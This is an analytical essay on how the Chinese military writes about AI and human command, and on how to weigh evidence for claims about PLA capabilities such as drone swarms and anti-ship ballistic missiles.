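Whether the PLA would let machines make decisions in war is a harder question because it concerns how the force would fight. Some Western officials had formed a view before most of the Chinese texts were written. In 2015 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, argued that authoritarian governments would naturally prefer full automation because they regard people as the weak link. He inferred this from the type of government, not from PLA writings.

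NBR's more recent *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption continues among senior officers, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal ones. It also lists obstacles, including unreliable systems and shortages of trustworthy data and qualified people.

PLA authors have consistently written the opposite of what Work predicted. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) describes a *PLA Daily* article from New Year's Eve 2024 whose author wanted AI to remain "a tool guided by human judgment". The author thought AI could help with data analysis, simulations and planning, but argued that a human commander can respond to changing situations and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while a program stays within the limits its designers set and rarely does anything original.

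Jaehwan Lim, a professor at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or Party control. He used keywords and nearby phrases to count the articles that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. He found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

Lim presents this 3.4-fold rise as a message that the newspaper repeats more and more often. Much of the rise comes from the newspaper's growing coverage of AI, since articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems went from 967 to 2,513 in the same period. The share of these articles that explicitly stated human authority rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the statements of human authority grew only slightly faster than coverage of that subject. They are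 still useful evidence, because the editors kept including them when they could have dropped them as their enthusiasm for AI grew.

Lim treats keyword counts as a record of what the PLA has authorized in print, and acknowledges that they can't show what officers believe. The counts also give little detail about what terms mean. "Human control" can mean that an officer approves every shot, or that an officer switches on an air-defence system and keeps the power to stop it. PLA authors use the American scale that runs from a human "in the loop" to "on the loop" to "out of the loop". In Lim's summary, these authors let commanders delegate limited tasks as long as the commanders can intervene.

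The "virtual commander" experiment is poor evidence that anyone meant to give a machine supreme command in a real war. The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* reports that researchers in Shijiazhuang gave an AI program "supreme command authority" in large computer war games, and contrasts this with the US Army, where AI only advises. But the program commanded only simulated units, and it apparently stood in for human commanders because too few were available for the simulations. The researchers also cited the principle that the Party commands the gun, which counts against any such intention.

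### Whether Xi is testing the promise

Lim's essay is about a tension between these articles and what Xi has done to the officer corps. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. That left only one of the six officers Xi had appointed to the Commission in 2022, Zhang Shengmin, who had made his career in discipline inspection and had never commanded troops in the field.

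Meanwhile the PLA was buying AI for decision support. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul suggested that leaders who did not fully trust the chain of command might want such systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim links the turn to AI with the purges, which he sees as a sign of distrust in human commanders, and thinks it reflects a hope that machines can compensate for them. The *PLA Daily* has told officers for years that experienced commanders are irreplaceable, so if Lim is right, Xi is imposing on the PLA an idea that its own newspaper rejects.

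He also argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report that their units are ready when they aren't. A decision-support program trained on readiness reports, logistics figures and personnel records would learn from that false information. A program that finds ships in satellite images would be much less affected, because it learns from sensor data. The risk is therefore greatest in the systems that would best make up for missing commanders.

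PLA authors discuss fear of the purges and bad data for military AI separately. Lim found about 340 articles that connect AI with the quality or management of data. The phrase 数据造假 (data fabrication) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. He found no article that connects fear of the purges with bad data for military AI. Such an article would blame Xi's campaign, so PLA authors may see the connection but be unable to publish it. Lim does not claim to know whether they see it. He argues that an army that can't discuss a problem in its own newspaper can't work on it there either, but staff officers could still discuss it in classified reports.

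The essay's argument about data is stronger than its claim about Xi's motive. The data argument depends on incentives that the Commission itself acknowledged when it warned against "fabricated training results" in disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025. Xi called for faster intelligentization in October 2017, more than eight years before the investigations of Zhang and Liu, so the policy cannot have begun as a remedy for their removal. He may have found a new use for it since then, but he does not propose replacing commanders with AI in any of the official statements.

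Buying decision-support software does not contradict what PLA authors have written, because they want AI to process information and draft options, as such software does. An inexperienced general who uses a good planning program still makes the decision. The contradiction that Lim describes would arise if the PLA let a system issue orders without approval in matters that its authors reserve for people. Neither the procurement requests, as he summarizes them, nor the newspaper contains evidence of that.

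The situation has partly changed since August. By late September the Politburo had expelled Zhang and Liu from the Party and the military, and important posts were still empty, according to The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). In November, observers identified new theatre commanders from insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing, The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reported. Xi is evidently still appointing people to lead joint operations. This fits Joel Wuthnow's view, cited by Lim, that the disruption is temporary, though new commanders may have little of their predecessors' experience.

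### Party control or ethics

PLA authors probably have more than one reason for insisting on human command. The simplest is that they don't think the technology is good enough. The engineers and officers in Bresnick's study doubted that China could develop trustworthy military AI, and the New Year's Eve article expressed doubt that AI could be original. If unreliability were the only reason, PLA authors should insist on human command less as the systems improve. But AI has improved enormously since 2018, and they now repeat the point slightly more often per article on AI.

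An ethical explanation has some support. PLA authors often argue that only a person can bear responsibility for war, and a 2021 Chinese government position paper for UN talks on conventional weapons called for weapons to remain under human control. But "responsibility" could equally mean accountability to superiors or moral responsibility for deaths. Lim doesn't count the articles that appeal to civilian lives or the laws of war, so his figures can't test the ethical explanation directly.

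Party control of the armed forces has much better support in the leadership's own texts. The Central Committee's 2025 recommendations on the military put the Party's absolute leadership and the final responsibility of the Commission's chairman ahead of anything about AI. In Xinhua's Chinese report of the July 2026 session, Xi tells the Politburo to ensure that the gun always obeys the Party (确保枪杆子永远听党指挥) before he turns to unmanned technology. Xinhua's English report puts unmanned technology before Party control and omits the phrase about the gun.

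The *PLA Daily* articles, however, rarely give this reason. In Lim's collection, arguments about commanders and the battlefield outnumber arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one. He warns against taking the ratio at face value, because an officer who defends the commander's authority in professional terms may also be defending his profession against political interference. Still, an analyst who attributes the articles to Party control supplies a motive that most of the writers don't state.

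Yuan Yun's 2019 article on command authority offers a rough test of whether ethics or Party control better explains the limits it places on machines. One might expect a writer concerned mainly with the ethics of killing to restrict lethal weapons at every level. Yuan and his co-authors would let machines run air defence, which can kill aircrews, except in politically sensitive cases. They would have people decide when to start and stop the fighting. Party control explains that division better than ethics does. They would also keep mass-casualty weapons under human control, but that fits both explanations, and a single article can't settle the matter.

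Party control is a better explanation for keeping a human at the top of the chain of command than for keeping one in the middle. A leadership that distrusts its generals could use AI to bring more decisions to Beijing. Lim notes that operational authority may already run through Xi and his personal staff more than through the depleted Commission. If a program showed that staff the whole battle and drafted the orders, they could overrule a theatre commander within minutes. The military would still obey the Party, but the experienced commander whom the *PLA Daily* calls irreplaceable would have little left to decide.

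## Checking a reading against evidence outside the texts

Speeches and newspaper articles cannot show whether Xi's staff have a program that drafts orders for a whole theatre, or whether it would work in a war. To find out, an analyst has to look at what the PLA and its suppliers research, buy, build and practise. Such evidence exists for every step from a published idea to proficiency in war, but it becomes scarcer at the later steps, where it is most useful.

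### What each kind of evidence can confirm

Research papers confirm that particular people at a particular institution have worked on a problem, but engineering journals also publish proposals about how to fight, much like those in the *PLA Daily*. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics*, a June 2026 study of PLA thinking about drones from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, describes one such proposal, published in *Ordnance Industry Automation* in 2025. Staff of two PLA universities suggested that drone swarms launched from ships could provide fire support for a landing.

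Patents mislead in another way, because an applicant needs a new idea but not a working machine. The earliest known application for swarm technology by a PLA-affiliated applicant dates from 2009, and Chinese state television was still presenting new swarm launchers 17 years later.

Chip orders are evidence of whether a laboratory has the means to do the work it describes. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized processors, so a laboratory without access to them can't be training one, whatever its director publishes. But an order for these processors doesn't prove that the buyer is training a model, because weather bureaus use them too. A reseller may place the order for a buyer it doesn't name, and an institute can rent computing power without buying any chips. Orders for large processors are also weak evidence about drones, because software that recognizes a vehicle can run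 on a cheap chip like those in phones.

Tenders and contracts are better evidence. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and CSET has also published a study of 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from the same two years. A request shows that an office wanted a product and expected to pay for it, and an award also names the supplier. Neither shows that the supplier delivered the product or that soldiers use it. The most sensitive purchases are probably missing, and a project in a two-year-old notice may since have failed.

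A parade confirms that an object exists and that the leadership wants people to see it. At air shows, manufacturers are also trying to sell their products. The PLA carried its GJ-11 stealth drone on a truck in a 2019 parade and showed it at the Zhuhai air show in 2021. Some time after the 2024 show, the trade publication FlightGlobal still wrote that little was known about the drone.

Construction is harder to fake than a written claim, and expensive to do for show. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, points to civilian ferries that China has spent years modifying to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, and to dozens of air bases that it has hardened against attack. Construction is less useful for judging military AI, because satellites can't photograph new software.

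Exercises are the first evidence that people can use what they have. How much they confirm depends largely on whether the participants could have failed. *Peace Disease*, by CSIS researchers, describes PLA exercises as often scripted, predictable or too easy, according to Ma (2026) in the Fortune article *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*. The researchers found Chinese studies that call heavily scripted pilot training "nanny-style". Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, gives the exercises more credit, arguing that the PLA uses its operations around Taiwan to 拿敌练兵, "use the enemy to train the troops", and that even scripted ones familiarize commanders with complex joint operations and with Taiwan's forces. Both can be right, since a staff can learn its procedures from a scripted exercise but not what to do when the plan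 fails.

The conditions of a test matter as much as its result, including how many attempts there were, who chose the target, and whether anyone jammed the link. Developers have little reason to publish failures. Foreign governments can sometimes confirm a missile test with their own radars and satellites, but they can't use radar to determine whether a drone chose its own route.

Observed performance is the most direct evidence available in peacetime. Foreign pilots and sailors who meet Chinese crews can judge how well those crews fly or handle a ship, though not in combat. The German research institute SWP accepts in *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’* that a final assessment of how well the PLA fights is possible only after an actual conflict.

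Much of this evidence is also getting harder to find. China's rules on online military information, in force since 1 March 2025, cover photographs and maps as well as essays. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #1* (2025) predicted that they would curb what internet users and military bloggers share about troop movements and equipment. Foreign analysts have long used such posts to check official accounts.

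### One claim from start to finish: autonomous drone swarms

The claim that the PLA can fight with autonomous drone swarms has three parts, and evidence for it often supports only one. "Swarm" means that the drones coordinate with each other and are not just numerous. "Autonomous" means that they divide up the work without an operator steering each one. "Fight" means that a unit can do this when ordered, against an enemy who jams the signals and shoots back.

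According to ISW, PLA authors have been writing about swarms for years, and by 2021 they had identified them as a technology in which China might surpass the United States. On 25 March 2026, a *PLA Daily* article argued from the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East that AI-driven swarms would be the next stage of unmanned combat. The article acknowledged that jamming had limited drones in Ukraine and predicted that better AI would solve the problem. This written evidence is plentiful and recent, but it concerns future capabilities.

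China's public demonstrations provide more substantial evidence. On the same day as that article, the state broadcaster CCTV released footage of a PLA swarm system called Atlas. Each launcher carries 48 drones, and one command system is supposed to coordinate 96 drones from two launchers. The shared date suggests a publicity effort, so the article and the footage shouldn't count as independent confirmations. The footage is still good evidence that the launcher exists. It can't show how autonomous the drones are, because drones can also stay in formation by following preprogrammed routes, as hundreds do in light shows.

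One aircraft can be counted several times if sources give it different names. FlightGlobal lists the Nine Sky and the Jetank as two new Chinese aircraft at the 2024 Zhuhai show, and describes the Jetank as a "swarm carrier" that can release dozens of small drones. ISW, citing Chinese sources, describes a drone carrier called Jiutian that could coordinate 100 drones. Jiutian (九天) means "nine heavens" or "nine skies", so all three names may well refer to the same aircraft.

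The best-documented case on purchases is China's conversion of more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighters into one-way attack drones with automatic flight control, which Reuters reported in March 2026. ISW's analysts list the drones as a sign of the PLA's interest in swarms. But an autopilot only keeps an aircraft on its course, and nothing in the report, as ISW relays it, describes the J-6s coordinating with each other as a swarm would. Two hundred old jets arriving together would still be dangerous, because air defences would have to deal with them all.

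For exercises, the most useful source is a US Army study, *China Accelerates Modernization by Applying Lessons From Russia-Ukraine War* (2025). It describes a good deal of practice with drones:

- An artillery unit in the Southern Theatre Command found targets with its own drones, sent them straight to the fire direction center, and used the drones again to check the damage.
- A special operations brigade received an order without notice, set up a drone control station and passed targets to its command post under simulated jamming.
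- A brigade of the 71st Group Army used drones to scout for its soldiers while ground robots led them into buildings.

In each case the drones scouted for people or assisted them. None of the exercises in the study was an attack by an autonomous swarm.

Nobody has proved the concept in war either. Russia and Ukraine have both experimented with swarms, but small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video link, still dominate the fighting there. A more general reason for doubt is that a swarm attacking moving forces has to find and recognize targets nobody listed beforehand, which Jones and colleagues consider one of the PLA's probable wartime weaknesses.

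| Version of the claim | Likelihood in December 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The PLA wants swarms and is developing them | Almost certain | High |
| It can fly several dozen drones under one command system in a test | Likely | Moderate |
| Some ordinary units own swarm systems and train with them | Roughly even | Low |
| It can fight effectively with autonomous swarms against an enemy who jams and shoots | Unlikely | Moderate |

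Likelihood here means how probable the claim is, and confidence means how good the evidence for that estimate is. Secrecy is the main reason confidence in the last row isn't high. The PLA would have good reason to hide a swarm that worked under jamming, and civilian AI is improving fast enough that the missing part could be software that leaves no visible trace.

### Whether the PLA is learning the right lesson

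ISW's analysts mainly argue that earlier investment in swarms and large, sophisticated drones has skewed the PLA's reading of the war in Ukraine, where cheap expendable drones have mattered most. As one example, they cite a March 2026 *PLA Daily* commentary that praised the battlefield successes of Rubikon, Russia's drone warfare center, but left out its use of low-cost drones. They also think officers have little incentive to question official policy while Xi is purging the senior ranks.

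They relied mainly on prominent outlets such as the *PLA Daily* and CCTV, with some material on procurement and exercises, and did not attempt a full survey. That makes the argument from omission fairly weak, because an officer may know about cheap drones without writing about them in the *PLA Daily*. Their analysts also treat a university textbook, the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, as doctrine, and date Xi's call for intelligentization three years too late. The earlier date would help their case, since it gives the PLA longer to become attached to the idea before Russia invaded Ukraine.

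*Learning Without Bleeding*, an October CSIS study by Lee and Bondar (2026), gives a less discouraging account. It traces how quickly Chinese analysts notice innovations in Ukraine and how the PLA turns the lessons into training, procurement, hardware and force structure. The two studies partly address different questions, since an organization can learn quickly and still prefer the lessons that suit its plans. ISW also allows that the PLA's approach may eventually prove better.

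ISW's analysts stated what would show that they were wrong or that the PLA had changed course: purchases on a Ukrainian scale, training for large numbers of FPV pilots, and drone companies within ordinary combined-arms brigades. Outsiders might be able to observe all three.

### What people who have met the PLA report

*Peace Disease* draws on interviews, most of them anonymous, with military operators and officials who had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air or on land. Jones and colleagues combined these with published sources, including translated Chinese documents. They say they wanted to balance a literature that concentrates on the PLA's strengths. Because they looked for weaknesses, as Bresnick did in Chinese journals, their findings can't show how the PLA's weaknesses and strengths compare overall.

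Their first concern is command, which a military commander and a political commissar share in PLA units. Party leaders value this arrangement because it reinforces their control, but in combat the two could disagree, and the need to agree could slow them down and discourage initiative. The PLA would also struggle to supply forces far from China, where it has few bases and limited transport. Jones and colleagues call submarine and anti-submarine warfare its "Achilles' heel", though the navy is working on it. The joint commands created in the past decade should help the services fight together, but habits and culture will take longer to change. The air force last shot down a manned aircraft in 1967, and observers cited by Ma say it is far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones.

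Jones and colleagues mention AI as a field in which China is investing heavily, but it is not on this list of weaknesses. They warn that equipment and technology don't directly produce an effective force. Their account of command differs from PLA writings mostly in that it is about people.

PLA authors who want AI in headquarters usually assume that decisions are slow because people process information slowly. Observers such as Timothy Heath of RAND, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall*, instead point to a system of approvals and top-down control that gives commanders little reason to act on their own. Better software would help with slow information processing but would do much less about slow approvals, because an officer who needs a commissar's agreement would wait just as long for it, however good the software's plan was.

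The software would also need sound data. FPRI (2025), a research institute in Philadelphia, shares Lim's concern about bad training data and adds that politically filtered intelligence could leave China overconfident at the start of a war over Taiwan. The argument is conditional, and outsiders don't know what data the PLA uses. NBR describes how simulations might make up for the shortage of real data by training inexperienced staff and supplying material for a future "command brain". But a simulated enemy does only what its programmers thought of, so a system built on this data would reflect their assumptions.

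The US Army study gives a more favourable view of PLA training and also contains its most useful admission of failure. After a 2024 exercise by the 85th Medium Combined-Arms Brigade went badly, a review found that different arms had cooperated poorly and that earlier training had concentrated on commanders at battalion level and above. Junior soldiers had never learned to coordinate without instructions. The PLA responded with smaller and more frequent training at lower levels, and the brigade did noticeably better in later exercises.

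This is compatible with *Peace Disease*, because a brigade can improve and still be mediocre. Jones and colleagues describe how far the PLA is from being good at joint operations, while the Army's analysts describe the direction it is moving. The Army's evidence is not fully independent, because some of its accounts of exercises come from the *PLA Daily*, CCTV and the state-run Global Times. When foreigners know of a drill only from a Chinese newspaper, the report is another Chinese text and raises the same questions about who wrote it and why. The study also misdates the goal of a "world-class" military to 2035.

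The PLA doesn't measure itself by technology alone. The Department of War reports that it judges its concepts and capabilities against a "strong enemy", meaning the United States. Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* cites a December 2024 brief by the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, which found that PLA authors had been discussing "new quality combat forces" for decades. The Chinese scholars in Jamestown's article warn against treating technical progress as the main sign of modernization. They want people who are both technically competent and politically reliable, and a parade of drones can't show whether the PLA has them. A foreign analyst who judges the PLA by counting launchers is therefore using a cruder standard than these scholars do.

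Some specialists think the search for weaknesses has gone too far. Erickson (2024), in *What the Pentagon's New Report on Chinese Military Power Reveals*, argues that a military in as much disarray as some people imagine could not develop, deploy and exercise as the PLA clearly does. This argument is strong against anyone who expects the PLA to collapse, but weaker against Jones and colleagues, who accept that China has improved almost across the board and whose doubts can hold even if shipyards deliver on time, since commanders and commissars may still disagree.

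Tirk and Heath disagree about intent. Heath thinks half-hearted reforms show that combat readiness is a secondary priority at best. Tirk thinks the Chinese military is focused on becoming able to fight and win wars but has not yet reached its 2027 benchmark. The physical evidence favours Tirk, since a leadership that cared little about fighting would be unlikely to have spent years converting ferries and hardening air bases. Tirk expects the recent purges to hinder the leadership of large joint operations but hardly affect the line units' ability to fight. Similarly for AI, a purge in Beijing could delay a theatre's command software but have little effect on a company of soldiers learning to fly drones.

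### When the writings were a good guide: the anti-ship ballistic missile

In one well-documented precedent, Chinese writings pointed to a real weapon, an anti-ship ballistic missile, before outsiders could confirm that China had it. Such a missile flies most of its course like any other ballistic missile, then its warhead uses a seeker and small fins to steer towards a ship. Sensors on land, at sea or in space have to find the ship first. The Chinese version is based on the DF-21, whose range of more than 1,500 kilometres would threaten American aircraft carriers well beyond Taiwan.

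Erickson and Yang (2009), in *Using the Land to Control the Sea?*, examined what Chinese analysts had published about anti-ship ballistic missiles. They concluded that the literature showed the Chinese were deeply interested and were working through the issues, including the technical ones, but did not establish that China had an effective missile of this kind or was close to having one.

Andrew Erickson weighed his evidence in the same way in *Facing A New Missile Threat From China*, which he wrote for a general audience. He writes that authoritative Chinese military documents "suggest" a serious interest. For the claim that Beijing was actually pursuing a missile based on the DF-21, he relies on US government sources, which he describes as consistent. He begins his discussion of the missile's effect on the balance of power with "if fielded". A reader can see which source supports which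 step, and could reject one step while accepting the others.

Governments soon provided confirmation. According to a 2011 Taiwanese defence report cited in Jamestown Foundation's *China Channels Billy Mitchell*, a later article by Erickson, China had produced and deployed a small number of the missiles in 2010. In December 2010 Admiral Robert Willard, who led US Pacific Command, compared the missile's status to "initial operational capability", the Western term for a system that its first users can operate. He added that China would probably see it that way and would keep testing for several more years. A week later Vice Admiral David Dorsett said the PLA likely had the satellites, command structure and ground processing to support the missile.

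The Chinese writings were a good guide for reasons an analyst could have checked in 2009. They concerned one weapon, and China already had the missile it would be built from. The force that would operate it, then called the Second Artillery, had published a feasibility study in 2003. Foreign governments were tracking the programme independently. The literature on swarms is similar in some ways, since working launchers and cheap drones exist. But "swarm" covers systems as different as 96 small quadcopters and robots waiting on the seabed, and no foreign government has publicly confirmed that a PLA unit can fight with one.

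The case also shows that sceptics can be right about the texts even when the capability is close. Erickson and Yang were correct that the texts didn't prove China was close to having the missile, yet China deployed it about a year after their article appeared.

The texts and the governments together established that the missile was in service, but it is still uncertain whether a crew could use it against a carrier in wartime. Attacking a carrier requires finding a moving ship, passing on its position before it has gone far, and learning afterwards whether the missile struck. In 2026, 16 years after the first deployment, Jones and colleagues still count this kind of targeting among the PLA's probable weaknesses.

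### Writing up the finding

A careful reading can still turn into a bad sentence, usually because the writer drops a qualification to save space. Consider this one, which combines several common mistakes:

> Chinese military doctrine calls for dominance in intelligentized warfare by 2027, and the PLA can already overwhelm Taiwan's air defences with autonomous swarms of 96 drones.

"Doctrine" overstates the source's authority, since most writing on swarms comes from newspapers and journals. The date is for the PLA's centenary goals, not for intelligentization. The second half infers a capability against a particular opponent from television footage, and doesn't indicate how sure the writer is.

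To correct it, the writer should name each source and its rank, and print the Chinese term if the conclusion depends on it. A target needs a verb such as "wants" or "plans". What the leadership intends and what the force can do belong in separate sentences, because the evidence for them is different. The finding should also include a likelihood, a level of confidence and the observation that would change the judgement:

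The PLA wants to use drone swarms and is developing them. Its official dictionary of military terms, reissued in November 2026, has an entry for "saturation attack by unmanned swarms" (无人集群饱和攻击), and state television has shown a system that is supposed to coordinate 96 drones. The leadership has published no deadline for fielding such systems. The PLA can probably fly a swarm of this size in a test, but is unlikely to be able to use one effectively against an enemy who jams and shoots back (moderate confidence). Reports from outside China of an ordinary unit doing so in an unscripted exercise would change this judgement.

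The corrected version is several times as long, and an editor may well want to shorten it. The editor can cut the television footage first, because the conclusion hardly depends on it. The words "in a test" have to stay, because without them the first half of that sentence would read as a claim about war.
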